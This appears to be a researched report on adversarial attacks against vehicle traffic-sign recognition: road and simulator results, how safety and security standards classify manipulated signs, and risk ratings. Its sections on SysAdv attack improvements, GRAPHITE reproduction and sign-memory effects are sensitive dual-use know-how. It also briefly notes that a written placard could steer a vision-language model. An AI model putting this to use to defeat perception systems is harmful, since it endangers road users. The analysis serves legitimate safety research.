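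In this model, hiding is never the easier of the two. Since *x* lies between 0 and 1, *x*ᵐ is at most *x*, and 1 − (1 − *x*)ᵐ is at least *x*. The two probabilities are equal only if there is a single chance, or if the attack always works or never does.

Wang, Xie and colleagues used measures of this kind to re-evaluate the published attacks on research models. Even when the attacker had full access to the model, RP2's success rate was 56.8% per frame but only 6.6% at system level. The simple formula gives a similar figure, 5.9%, for succeeding five times out of five when each attempt has a 56.8% chance.

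The road tests do not fit well with the idea that sign memory protected the production cars. The one car without sign memory resisted every attack, probably because the stickers failed to transfer to it. The car that missed the stop sign did have memory, so the two attacks that succeeded on it must have worked throughout the approach, or at least whenever a detection would have counted.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful for stickers, which do not change between frames. If a given set of stickers either hides the sign for the whole approach or never hides it, the hiding rate is *x*, however large *m* is. The results on the road looked rather like this, since every combination worked three times out of three or not at all. *x*ᵐ is therefore a low estimate of how often a hiding attack will succeed.

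Paterson and colleagues' limit of 1% on frames with a false stop sign also looks too high for a system that remembers signs. If one false detection were enough to put a sign into memory, and errors were independent, a system at that limit would have about an 82% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁷⁰) of detecting at least one phantom sign during an 80-metre approach of about 170 frames.

Designers can keep the system from reacting to a single false detection by making it wait for several detections in a row. If each frame has an independent 1% chance of error, the probability of four errors in a row is one in 100 million. A poster that the detector mistakes for a sign in most frames passes this check easily, so the rule protects against chance errors much better than against a deliberate attack.

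### From missed frames to missed stops

Before the tests on production cars, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) examined whether attacks that hide a sign in many frames also make a car drive past it. Wang, Luo and colleagues printed full-size stop signs with published attacks on them and filmed the signs from the position of a car in its lane, at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They measured how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance bands, then fed those detection rates into a driving simulator with a tracker, a route planner and speed control. A run counted as a violation if the simulated car crossed the stop line.

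The strongest attack, RP2 against YOLO v2, had an average success rate of 71.2%, but it caused no violations. None of the other attacks caused any either, at 25, 30 or 35 mph. The detection rates by distance explain most of the result for RP2:

| Distance from the sign | Clean sign detected | RP2 sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
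| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m (four bands) | 0% | 0% |

The 71.2% is the average share of missed detections across all nine bands. In five of those bands the detector never found the sign, with or without stickers, so the stickers made no difference. Between 10 and 20 metres it found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one. The attack made a large difference only in the last metre before filming stopped, when it was too late to matter.

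SIB hid the sign from YOLO v3, a better detector, at long range. But at 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to brake, and between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames. The tracker had registered the sign before the car had to brake.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then used what they had learned about the whole vehicle to improve the attacks. Their method, SysAdv, makes two changes to the search for a pattern. The first is in how much weight the search gives to each apparent size of the sign. A sign of width *L* at distance *D* appears *s* = *fL*/*D* pixels wide, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. If the car moves at constant speed, the number of frames showing the sign at size *s* is proportional to 1/*s*², so the camera records a sign about four times as often at around 50 pixels as at around 100. Earlier attacks weighted all sizes equally,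 which gave too much weight to close views.

The second change restricts the search to distances that affect the outcome, from where the detector begins to find the clean sign down to the minimum braking distance. In the table below, this is the "critical range", and each arrow points from the original attack to the improved one.

| Attack and detector | Frames missed, all distances | Frames missed, critical range | Violations |
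|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 33.1% → 84.6% | 25 mph: 0% → 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 53.3% → 70.4% | 33.8% → 65.6% | 25 mph: 0% → 40%; 30 mph: 0% → 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 41.0% → 62.3% | 26.6% → 57.4% | 25 mph: 0% → 10%; 30 mph: 0% → 80%; 35 mph: 0% → 100% |

RP2's overall frame rate rose by only 17 percentage points, yet violations went from none to every run. A maker who relied on the frame rate would have overestimated the danger before the change, and one who relied on the old attacks' simulated violation rate would have badly underestimated it afterwards. The attacks also work better at higher speeds, because a faster car has to detect the sign from farther away, where it looks smaller and is easier to hide. The 10% at 25 mph required a further adjustment to smooth the pattern.

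The original violation rate of zero also depended on hard braking, at 6 m/s². At a gentler 3.4 m/s², a car travelling at 35 mph needs about 36 metres to stop, up from 20. Under those conditions, the unimproved FTE attack on YOLO v5 caused violations in 20% of runs with the tracker settings of Baidu's Apollo and in 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. An older attack that hides pedestrians with a printed T-shirt led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs even before SysAdv improved it.

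SysAdv would probably be less effective against the sign memory in recent cars. The simulated tracker dropped a sign after a set number of consecutive missed frames (six in Apollo's case), so an attack could succeed by hiding the sign briefly before the braking point, even if the detector had found it earlier. A car that keeps the sign in memory until passing it would still stop.

The gap between an attack's effect on individual camera frames and its effect on driving has since become a standard reason to test whole vehicles. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the 2023 result as a central motivation for its hardware tests, in which the car's reactions affect what its camera records next.

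The gap also affects some appearing attacks, which the simple formula would not predict. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians in printed T-shirts stand close together on the pavement so that a car's detector reports a stop sign. Several arrangements produced a high ratio of stop-sign to pedestrian detections, yet the vehicle did not stop. *Dynamic Deception* leaves the cause for future work. One possible cause is a rule that requires several detections in a row, which would block an attack that works often but intermittently.

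### Production-car tests since 2025

Many new attacks still have results only for research models. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) use moving lights to draw patterns in near-infrared, which cameras record but people cannot see. They report high success rates on 12 models at up to 20 metres. Given the drop from 51.6% to 6.67%, such rates may not carry over to a production car.

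An appearing attack worked on two recent production cars. Ma and colleagues tested their DiffSign posters, which look like street art or advertisements, on cars from two unnamed leading brands. One car could not recognize stop signs, so they tested it with a phantom 5 km/h limit. They tested the other with a phantom "Children Crossing" sign. They placed the posters either straight ahead or to the side and drove past ten times in each arrangement, on a sunny afternoon, while an observer in the back seat watched the displays. After each run they drove the car away until its memory had cleared, so that an old detection could not count as a new success.

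The false sign appeared on the display in 97% of runs. This fits the formula for sign memory, by which an appearing attack with five independent chances succeeds 97% of the time even if each chance works only half the time. Wang had already said in the UC Irvine release that memory makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected", but the road tests on the four car models had covered only hiding attacks.

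Ma and colleagues' result is good evidence against a claim that these two recognisers rarely report signs that are not there. It is weaker evidence about what the cars would do next, because an attack counted as successful if the sign merely appeared on a display. A phantom speed limit changes only the display in some cars, but in others it may feed into cruise control, as the altered 35 mph sign did in McAfee's Tesla.

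Retroreflective patches, which need headlights to work, have also fooled production cars. *Trapped by Their Own Light* (Tsuruoka, Sato et al., 2025) reports that the attack succeeded in 60% of attempts on a 2024 Toyota Yaris and 75% on a 2024 Nissan E-Note. In the earlier test on four car models, every attack on the speed-limit functions had failed, but that test used only ordinary printed stickers in sunshine. A manufacturer that had cited those failures as evidence that speed-limit recognition resists altered signs would have had to reopen its safety case about a year later.

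## Which safety and security standards cover a manipulated sign?

Suppose someone puts stickers with a computed pattern on a public stop sign and a car drives past without stopping. As of December 2026, none of the main road-vehicle standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) clearly covers this case. A UN regulation on car cybersecurity requires manufacturers to consider a long list of threats. Stickered signs are not on the list, but a catch-all clause probably covers them.

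ISO divides these standards largely by what causes a failure, so the same missed stop sign can come under different standards:

| Why the car misses the stop sign | Standard |
|---|---|
| A memory fault corrupts the camera image | ISO 26262 |
| Low sun blinds a recogniser that is working as designed | ISO 21448 |
| A hacker breaks into the car's software and deletes the sign from its records | ISO/SAE 21434 |
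| Someone has put computed stickers on the sign | Open to dispute |

### Faults and performance limits

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electronics malfunction. In the sticker case nothing has broken, because the camera takes an accurate picture and the processor correctly computes the trained model's output. ISO 26262 also covers design errors, so a manufacturer could try to class the misreading as one. But engineers usually find design errors by checking a product against its specification, which is hard to do for a learned recogniser.

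ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), fits the failure much better. It deals with hazards from "functional insufficiencies", where a system works as built but is not good enough. It applies to functions that need proper awareness of the vehicle's surroundings and get it from complex sensors and algorithms. A recogniser that fails to detect a stop sign because of a few stickers has a performance insufficiency on any ordinary reading.

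However, ISO excludes "cybersecurity threats" from this standard. It also excludes deliberate actions that "clearly violate the system's intended use", which it calls feature abuse, but includes reasonably foreseeable misuse.

The feature-abuse exclusion seems to be about people who use the car, such as a driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel so that the car registers a hand. A person who puts stickers on a sign may never have sat in the car. The forerunner, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2019), defined feature abuse more broadly, as any "intentional alteration to the system operation", which arguably includes the effect of stickers. ISO's summary of that edition did not mention cybersecurity, so the main reason for excluding the sticker has changed from abuse in 2019 to cybersecurity in 2022.

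Under either edition, whether ISO 21448 covers a misread sign can depend on intent. If a road worker accidentally leaves a strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign, the standard covers the misreading. If McAfee's researchers put the same strip there to fool a Tesla, a safety engineer could call it a cybersecurity threat and leave it out, even though the camera records the same image.

A maker can partly get around this problem by testing altered signs as if they were damaged. That would work for the tape, which is simple enough to occur by chance, but it would work badly for computed stickers, which chance damage almost never reproduces. ISO lists the 2022 edition as due for revision, so its scope may change.

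### Attacks on the vehicle's assets

ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021 by ISO and the engineering association SAE International, covers cybersecurity in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, including their components and interfaces. Engineers first list the *assets*, the things worth protecting, such as software, cryptographic keys and data. They then work out how an attacker could compromise an asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and what harm would follow.

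The sticker touches no part of the vehicle, and the sign belongs to the highway authority and usually contains no electronics. The sticker leaves the camera, its wiring and the model's parameter file intact, but it compromises the integrity of the *reported sign*, a piece of data inside the car, as effectively as malware would. Whether the attack is in scope therefore depends on whether the analyst counts that data as an asset.

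Counting the reported sign as an asset seems the better reading, because the car acts on that data and a false value can hurt someone however it arose. But most of the usual security controls do not help against this attack. Encryption and access control keep intruders away from data and software, and an attacker who puts stickers on a sign needs access to neither.

*Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Naydenov and colleagues, 2021), a report from the European Union's cybersecurity agency and the European Commission's research centre, treats a manipulated sign as a security matter. It gives stickers on a stop sign as a typical attack on a vehicle's AI components. The report notes that people usually approach vehicle cybersecurity as the security of digital systems, whereas such attacks may not require access to the vehicle's internal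 systems. Dede and colleagues also attacked a traffic sign recognition model in tests on images. A sticker-like pattern made the model read a "keep right" sign as "priority road", and a second attack, which altered the whole image, made it report more than 100 signs where there were two.

They recommend adding these AI-specific risks to the traditional ones and repeating the security assessment throughout the model's life. At the time, they described the evidence as limited to theory and to experiments in laboratories and other controlled settings. Tests on production cars have since strengthened their case.

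### Standards that start from the safety argument

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is more recent and specific to AI. (A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is less formal than a full standard.) The scope of ISO/PAS 8800 includes undesired vehicle behaviour that results from "output insufficiencies" of an AI element. A missed stop sign is such an insufficiency, and ISO's summary of the scope does not list attacks among the exclusions.

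The difficulty arises earlier, in hazard and risk analysis, which ISO leaves to the vehicle-level work under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, or to more specific standards such as ISO/TS 5083 on automated driving. A team that follows ISO 21448 strictly may set aside a sticker on a sign as a cybersecurity threat. If it does, the team that builds the recogniser receives no safety requirement about altered signs, and it can follow ISO/PAS 8800 carefully without ever testing one. No heading in the ISO/PAS 8800 table of contents refers to attacks or security, although whole clauses cover data, testing, safety analysis and measures during operation.

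ISO also declines to set detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low residual risk, citing the wide range of AI applications and the speed at which the technology changes. It instead offers principles for building an assurance argument for each project, so a maker has to decide for itself how much resistance to stickers is enough. ISO's catalogue lists this document too as "to be revised", less than two years after its publication in December 2024.

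UL 4600 is organised around the safety case rather than a class of causes. It lists topics that the case must address and lets the maker decide how. Security is one of these topics, and the maker needs a security plan, but other standards cover its details. Koopman, the principal author of UL 4600, wants safety cases to address intentional abuse, so he would presumably expect a maker to deal with altered signs or explain why they do not matter.

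### The UN's list of threats

These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. *UN Regulation No. 155*, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE, 2025), is binding in the countries that apply it, and the European Union has required it for all new cars since July 2024. It applies to any car, van, lorry or trailer with at least one electronic control unit, so it includes ordinary cars in which TSR only informs the driver.

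The definitions do not settle whether a manipulated sign is covered. A *threat* is a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system, an organisation or a person, which easily includes stickers on a stop sign. But *cyber security* means protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and UNECE does not define what makes a threat "cyber".

Annex 5 lists 30 kinds of threat that every maker must consider, with examples of each. They include break-ins to the maker's servers, malware, forged radio messages and tampering with software updates. None of them mentions road signs or machine learning. Three of the examples come close:

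- *Accepting information from "an unreliable or untrusted source" (entry 6.1).* A sign that any passer-by can reach fits these words. But UNECE lists the entry under communication channels, and the prescribed countermeasure is to verify the authenticity and integrity of messages. A painted metal plate carries nothing that a car could verify in this way.
- *Interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors" (16.3).* Someone who shines infrared light into the camera may well be interfering with a sensor. A sticker leaves the camera working normally. The countermeasure here is security controls on systems with remote access, which would not help against either attack.
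- *Manipulating the information that a sensor collects (32.1).* UNECE's example is a magnet held near a sensor on the gearbox. Like the sticker, the magnet makes a working sensor produce misleading data. But the entry belongs to physical manipulation of the vehicle's own systems, and the person with the magnet has to reach the car.

The first entry fits better if the car uses a vision-language model. A placard with a written instruction to proceed is fairly literally a message from an untrusted source, even though the model receives it through the camera instead of a radio link.

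A phantom stop sign might also count as "spoofing", which means sending false messages under someone else's identity. A supplement listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023) improved the explanations and examples of spoofing threats, but the current examples, messages from other vehicles and satellite positioning signals, all arrive by radio.

In Annex 5, UNECE suggests that manufacturers could counter data manipulation attacks on sensors by comparing data from different sources. This would suit an altered sign well, since a car might compare the sign with its map. But the suggestion is optional and appears beside threats such as falsified mileage.

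Under the catch-all clause in paragraph 7.3.3, the maker must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment that considers all the threats in Annex 5 "as well as any other relevant risk". Given the published tests on production cars, it would be hard to argue that altered signs are irrelevant to a car whose cruise control follows recognised speed limits. Annex 5 also lists "safe operation of vehicle affected" first among the possible impacts that a threat analysis must consider.

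Still, the authority must refuse approval if a maker ignores a listed threat. Altered signs are not listed, so if a maker leaves them out, the authority has to think of them itself and then decide that they were relevant. The maker also has some reason to leave them out, because including them adds work. It must protect the vehicle against every risk that its own assessment identifies, find another countermeasure where those in Annex 5 are insufficient, and test its security measures before approval.

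UN working groups discussed several changes to Regulation 155 during 2026. *UN R155* (2026), from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects the papers of UN vehicle regulators, lists a British proposal from April to extend the threat table to cover companies that operate automated vehicles. The current rules address risks from a vehicle maker's suppliers but not from customers such as these operators, and a hacker who broke into an operator's computers could send unauthorised requests to its vehicles. Most of the other proposals deal with vehicles built in several stages, approval of separate components, software identification numbers and the division of work between authorities.

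None of these proposals concerns altered signs. The minutes of a September meeting, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), include an invitation for participants to consider "a general refresh of Annex 5". That would be an obvious time to add an entry for deceptive objects in the vehicle's surroundings, but the papers listed up to 20 November contain no such proposal.

### The new rules for driverless vehicles

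The global rules that the UN forum adopted in June 2026 are more promising for the sticker case because they concern how well the vehicle drives. They require a driverless system to comply with traffic laws and avoid collisions, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A vehicle that runs a stop sign because of stickers does badly on at least the traffic law requirement and the comparison with a competent human driver, regardless of who put the stickers there.

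An authority or a designated assessor reviews the maker's safety case. Inside Global Tech reports that the system must also have cybersecurity capabilities and safeguards against foreseeable misuse, such as disabling the manual controls while the car drives itself. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), regulators rely more on the safety case, the maker's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. An assessor can therefore ask what happens at a stickered sign even if no official test includes one. How often they will do so may depend on the official guidance for interpreting the rules, which was still a draft in mid-2026.

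The rules come in two legal forms, for two groups of countries. Countries that approve vehicles before sale generally use the first, a UN Regulation under a 1958 agreement. The United Nations (2026) notified them of this draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July 2026. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027. The second is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States. It takes effect in a country only through that country's own law.

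In the United States, adoption at the UN did not by itself oblige any maker to write a safety case. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked the public in January whether the draft was technically sound, whether it conflicted with existing American safety standards and how it might affect innovation. A country that decides it cannot adopt such a regulation has to explain why to the UN forum. U.S. states can also act on their own. In 2025, California proposed requiring a safety case from applicants for its driverless vehicle permits.

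Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up systems for authorising vehicles and licensing operators. In *UN automated driving regulation*, an article for the law firm Shoosmiths, Gardner (2026) expects the UN rules to supply much of the technical content. In July 2026 the government still had to write the secondary legislation and guidance, so the detailed requirements for a British safety case were undecided.

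Both UN texts apply only to systems that perform the whole driving task. The production cars that researchers have fooled with altered signs had a human driver, so Regulation 155 is the more relevant UN law for such cars.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their outputs. Where appropriate, the maker must take measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the article explicitly says include adversarial examples. A stop sign with stickers computed to make the model misread it is such an input, even if the attacker never touched the vehicle.

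However, Article 15 does not bind car makers directly. Under Article 2, most of the Act does not apply to high-risk AI in products governed by EU vehicle-approval law. Article 109 instead amends the EU's vehicle safety regulation so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, into account when it writes detailed rules for AI safety components in automated vehicles.

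This duty falls on the Commission, and the phrase "taking into account" leaves it considerable freedom. The European Commission (2022) adopted its approval rules for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles two years before the AI Act. A revision of those rules could turn Article 15 into a concrete requirement for makers, such as a test with altered signs. Until then, a maker cannot treat Article 15 as a settled design requirement, and an injured pedestrian would have trouble relying on it against the maker.

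### Does manipulation fall between safety and security?

A company could overlook the sticker while following every standard, because each team can cite the text of its own standard to justify passing the problem to the other. The safety engineers classify the sticker as an attack and pass it to the security team, since ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats. The security engineers look for a compromised component, interface or message and find none. They conclude that the recogniser is not good enough at recognising signs, which is a performance problem, and pass it back to the safety engineers.

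ISO intended these standards to be used together. ISO 21448 leaves cybersecurity to another standard but does not declare the risk acceptable. ISO 26262 requires companies to maintain communication between functional safety, cybersecurity and related disciplines. Regulation 155 requires approval authorities to employ staff with cybersecurity skills and knowledge of automotive risk assessment, and a footnote lists ISO 26262, the 2019 version of ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 together as examples. The regulation's catch-all clause covers relevant risks that Annex 5 leaves out.

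This is convincing as an answer about scope. A maker that knew about the published attacks could hardly claim that the standards, taken together, allowed it to ignore them. This is even clearer for a driverless vehicle, because its safety case has to support a claim about the risk of the whole vehicle, whatever the cause.

The reply is weaker on who does the work and how. A footnote about the qualifications of government examiners does not specify which of a manufacturer's teams should test signs altered with stickers. Regular meetings between the safety and security teams help only if someone raises the subject. None of these documents supplies a standard set of altered signs, a minimum attacker strength, or an acceptable failure rate. A security team can check that a message carries a valid signature, and a safety team can measure performance in fog, but neither has an equally established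 procedure for testing a sign designed to be misread.

So the standards mainly leave open who is responsible for a manipulated sign and how to test for one. In the small safety case for stop signs, the defeater about altered signs needs a named owner and an agreed test before anyone can dismiss it. The maker could give the job to the safety team, which already has the test tracks and sign images, and have the security team supply the attacks. The maker would then have to rate the risk, which safety and security engineers do on different scales.

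## How do analysts rate the risk of a manipulated sign, and how often is it attempted?

Suppose someone puts computed stickers on the stop sign at a suburban crossroads, and a driverless car that cannot detect the altered sign approaches at 50 km/h. A safety engineer would rate this danger with a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), from ISO 26262. A security engineer would use a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), from ISO/SAE 21434. Both would probably agree that the outcome could be fatal, but they would estimate its likelihood quite differently, and neither would have a record of real attacks to use.

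### The safety rating

In a HARA, analysts grade each hazardous event for severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries), for exposure, from E0 to E4, and for controllability, from C0 to C3 (the least controllable). The three grades determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. Level D requires the most rigorous development, and anything below A needs only ordinary quality management.

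Severity and controllability are easy to grade. Severity is S3 because a lorry on the main road could hit the car from the side. Controllability is C3 because a vehicle at this level of automation has no driver to fall back on. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) also assigns C3 to adversarial inputs for this reason. If an attentive driver were present, C1 would be more reasonable.

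Exposure is the hard one. Roughly, E4 is for situations that occur on almost every drive, E3 for once a month or more, E2 for a few times a year, and E1 for less than once a year for most drivers. With S3 and C3 fixed, the ASIL depends entirely on how the engineers describe the situation:

| Situation | Plausible exposure | ASIL |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching a stop sign | E4 | D |
| Approaching a stop sign with graffiti, stickers or damage | E3 | C |
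| Approaching a stop sign with computed stickers | E1 | A |

ISO 26262 requires teams to avoid describing situations so narrowly that the ASIL comes out too low, which favours the first row. But in that row, the recogniser would get ASIL D for missing stop signs even if nobody had ever made an adversarial sticker. HARA normally rates a hazard, such as a missed stop sign, whatever its cause. Pavlitska and colleagues include the cause in the hazard ("misclassification from crafted adversarial inputs"), so they have to decide how often people craft such inputs.

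No measurement can establish the frequency of manipulated signs in the way that weather records establish the frequency of fog. A city could have no signs altered with stickers for ten years and then have fifty in the week after a popular video. An average over drivers would also mislead, since a commuter might pass an altered sign twice a day while almost everyone else in the country never sees it.

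Engineers grade exposure separately from how well the car copes, but attackers, unlike fog, target whatever the recogniser handles badly. If the maker fixes the weakness, the attacker may give up or look for another, so the exposure depends on the design the engineers are trying to rate.

### The security rating

In a TARA, analysts rate how hard an attack would be rather than how often it happens. They rate its impact as negligible, moderate, major or severe, then score its difficulty on five factors: the time, expertise and equipment it needs, how much the attacker must know about the target, and the window of opportunity. More points mean a harder attack. A total of up to 13 gives high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

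Ghosh's 2024 University of Michigan-Dearborn dissertation, *Cyber-physical Security Analysis of Teleoperated Autonomous Road Vehicles*, applies these factors to cameras and the software that classifies their images. According to Ghosh, a layman can put tape on a traffic sign within a day, using public knowledge and no special equipment, and has unlimited opportunity. The last column below gives the scores for that attack. The other two columns use illustrative values for computed stickers, before and after someone publishes working code.

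| Factor | Computed stickers, no usable code | Computed stickers, usable code online | Tape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a week: 1 | A day: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
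| Total | 23 | 4 | 0 |
| Feasibility | Low | High | High |

Ghosh converts the two ratings to numbers between 0 and 2 and combines them as risk = 1 + impact × feasibility. A severe impact counts as 2, low feasibility as 1 and high feasibility as 2. Publishing the code raises feasibility from low to high, which raises the risk from 3 to 5, the maximum, although the car and the sign have not changed.

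The first column also depends heavily on a guess about how long the expert needs. If the expert needed only a month, the time score would fall from 17 to 4 and the total from 23 to 10, which counts as high feasibility. The score for tape leaves out the work of discovering where to put it, which McAfee's researchers did by experimenting on the car. Once they had published the method, a layman could copy it in minutes, but only against cars with the same camera.

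Ghosh describes the values as examples, and some of them do not fit the bands. An attack that dazzles the camera lens from a distance scores 34 points, which should make its feasibility very low, but the accompanying table rates it medium. The impact ratings have a firmer basis in one part of the dissertation, where Ghosh uses real crash data to rate different objects on the road. An analyst can learn from crash data how badly people get hurt at junctions, but not how many people will try to cause such a crash.

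Pavlitska and colleagues carry out both procedures from a shared description of the perception system. They list hazards and threats in parallel, rate them in separate tables and compare the resulting safety and security goals. They rate the placement of a crafted object in the scene as high impact, medium feasibility and high overall risk, and give the same ratings to a sticker on a vehicle that makes the model detect an empty road. They recommend reducing both risks, for instance by training the model on adversarial examples.

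They rate feasibility as medium because the attacker needs physical access or proximity. That makes sense for an object inside a garage but is less convincing for a stop sign, which stands on a public street all night. Ghosh counts the same access as unlimited opportunity, which is partly why the two analyses differ on the feasibility of a physical attack.

### Does published code make the attack easy?

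In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Hamon and Junklewitz (2023) of the European Commission's research centre tested the feasibility of an attack instead of estimating it. They tried to reproduce GRAPHITE, a published method for computing stickers that comes with public code. GRAPHITE first computes a pattern that covers the whole sign, then repeatedly removes the areas that contribute least and recomputes the rest. It stops when the attack no longer works and keeps the last pattern that succeeded.

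Even for the white-box version of GRAPHITE, the paper and code omitted necessary settings, and the researchers reproducing the attack had to fix faults in the code. Their version eventually fooled the classifier in 75.4% of simulated views, close to the published 77.5%. When they replaced GRAPHITE's set of simulated views with a different one, the rate fell to 55.0%, which suggests that the method had partly fitted its stickers to the views it was using.

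In another digital test, the attack succeeded in 70% of cases without extra disturbances and in 23% after a change of perspective. Success fell to between 7% and 18% when the sticker was slightly rotated, its colours were shifted, and the perspective, brightness and saturation of the whole image were changed. Hamon and Junklewitz then printed patterns on A4 paper and stuck them to a real European stop sign in a laboratory. The attack was fairly robust to changes in lighting, but a small change in the camera's angle could determine whether it worked.

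They concluded that the difficulty "would realistically lower any threat assessment" for this attack, which would move it part of the way from the middle column of the table above towards the first. This finding is the best evidence for any of these feasibility ratings, though it comes from one attack and a small team with limited time. It may also go out of date quickly, because much of the effort went into understanding and rewriting the code. Somebody only has to do that once, and Hamon and Junklewitz released their own version. An attacker would still have to do the printing and placing, but can practise those with a borrowed car.

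### Which ratings rest on data?

Two other studies cover a wider range of attacks. *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty and Chen, 2024) reviews 56 papers and scores how likely an attacker would be to use each of eight methods. The score is the product of three ratings, for ease of deployment, stealth and low cost, each of which can be 1, 2/3 or 1/3. A printed picture, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, scores the maximum of 1. A computed patch scores 0.67 because it looks odd, which lowers its stealth rating to 2/3. A laser attack, whose equipment can cost about $10,000, scores 0.04.

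These numbers are useful only as a ranking, since a score of 1 does not mean that someone is certain to use a printed picture. The formula also leaves out effectiveness, although Chakraborty and Chen list it among seven factors that matter, so a method that rarely works can still rank near the top. They call the values subjective and plan a user study to replace them.

Grosse and Alahi (2024) reviewed more than 170 papers in *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles* and introduced qualitative measures of exposure and severity. They found a need for more realistic security evaluations and more research on whole systems and on whether attacks transfer between models. An analyst can therefore base a rating on a large literature, but many of the papers do not cover what matters for a car in production.

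| Study | What it rates | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh | Tape on a sign | High feasibility | Example values |
| Pavlitska and colleagues | A crafted object in the scene | High impact, medium feasibility | Authors' judgement |
| Hamon and Junklewitz | GRAPHITE stickers | Lower threat than the published results suggest | Experiments |
| Chakraborty and Chen | A computed patch | 0.67 out of 1 | Authors' judgement |
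| Grosse and Alahi | AI attacks on vehicles in general | Qualitative grades | Literature review |

None of these ratings uses a count of real attacks. Pavlitska and colleagues call this the key limitation of their own analysis, which uses neither incident data nor a panel of experts. None of TARA's five factors concerns motive, either. Pulling a stop sign out of the ground would score about the same as putting tape on it, so an analyst cannot tell from the scores which an attacker would prefer.

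### Attempts outside the laboratory

In January 2026 the European Union's member states, the Commission and the EU cybersecurity agency published a joint assessment of 107 risks to connected and automated vehicles. According to the NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), nobody had yet recorded a direct attack on a vehicle's onboard AI. The experts the group consulted considered such attacks plausible, and it warned that a large-scale attack could easily kill people.

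The absence of recorded attacks is some evidence that they are rare, but the NIS Cooperation Group also points out that such an attack would be hard to prove or attribute. A police officer who finds stickers on a stop sign after a crash would probably take them for vandalism. An investigator would need the car's camera images and access to its recogniser to establish anything more, and would have to think to ask for them.

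People have long tampered with road signs in crude ways, for reasons unrelated to automated cars, and the results have sometimes been fatal. In 1996 three teenagers died in Florida when a truck hit their car at a junction where the stop sign was down. A jury convicted three young people of manslaughter for removing the sign, though an appeals court later overturned the convictions. Such cases can't be used to estimate how often people attempt attacks with computed stickers, which take preparation that a prank or a stolen souvenir does not.

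People also interfere with robotaxis on purpose. In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco found that placing a traffic cone on a driverless car's bonnet would immobilise it, and encouraged others to do the same. In February 2024, a crowd in the city set fire to a Waymo car. Some members of the public clearly have a motive to stop or damage these cars and are willing to do so in the street, but so far they have preferred methods that need no knowledge of machine learning.

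The closest thing to a popular use of computed patterns is against roadside cameras, not road signs. *Fighting Flock* (Schappert, 2026) reports that opponents of Flock, a company whose cameras identify passing cars and read their number plates, are trying to evade the cameras in the United States with methods ranging from physical barriers to AI-generated patterns. One project, noRecognition, had its first public test at the Def Con security conference in August 2026. Its founder, Bill Swearingen, worked with the video producers Donut Media to cover a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computed pattern and drive it past a Flock camera.

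Swearingen trained a model by trial and error. The model generates a pattern, tests it against detection software, and adjusts it if the software still detects the object. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports about 31 million tests and patterns that defeated all 11 open-source detectors he tried. Swearingen said of the wrapped Toyota, "We proved it was effective."

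The details that came out in September were less impressive. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports that the camera was over 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle, and that Swearingen said it would not save a photograph below 75%. The camera still detected the car when its body was wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team had covered the windows too, which blocked the driver's view. Paganini's *Project noRecognition* (2026) also describes significant gaps between simulation and real-world use. The published sticker attacks showed a similar drop in effectiveness when researchers moved from open models to production cars.

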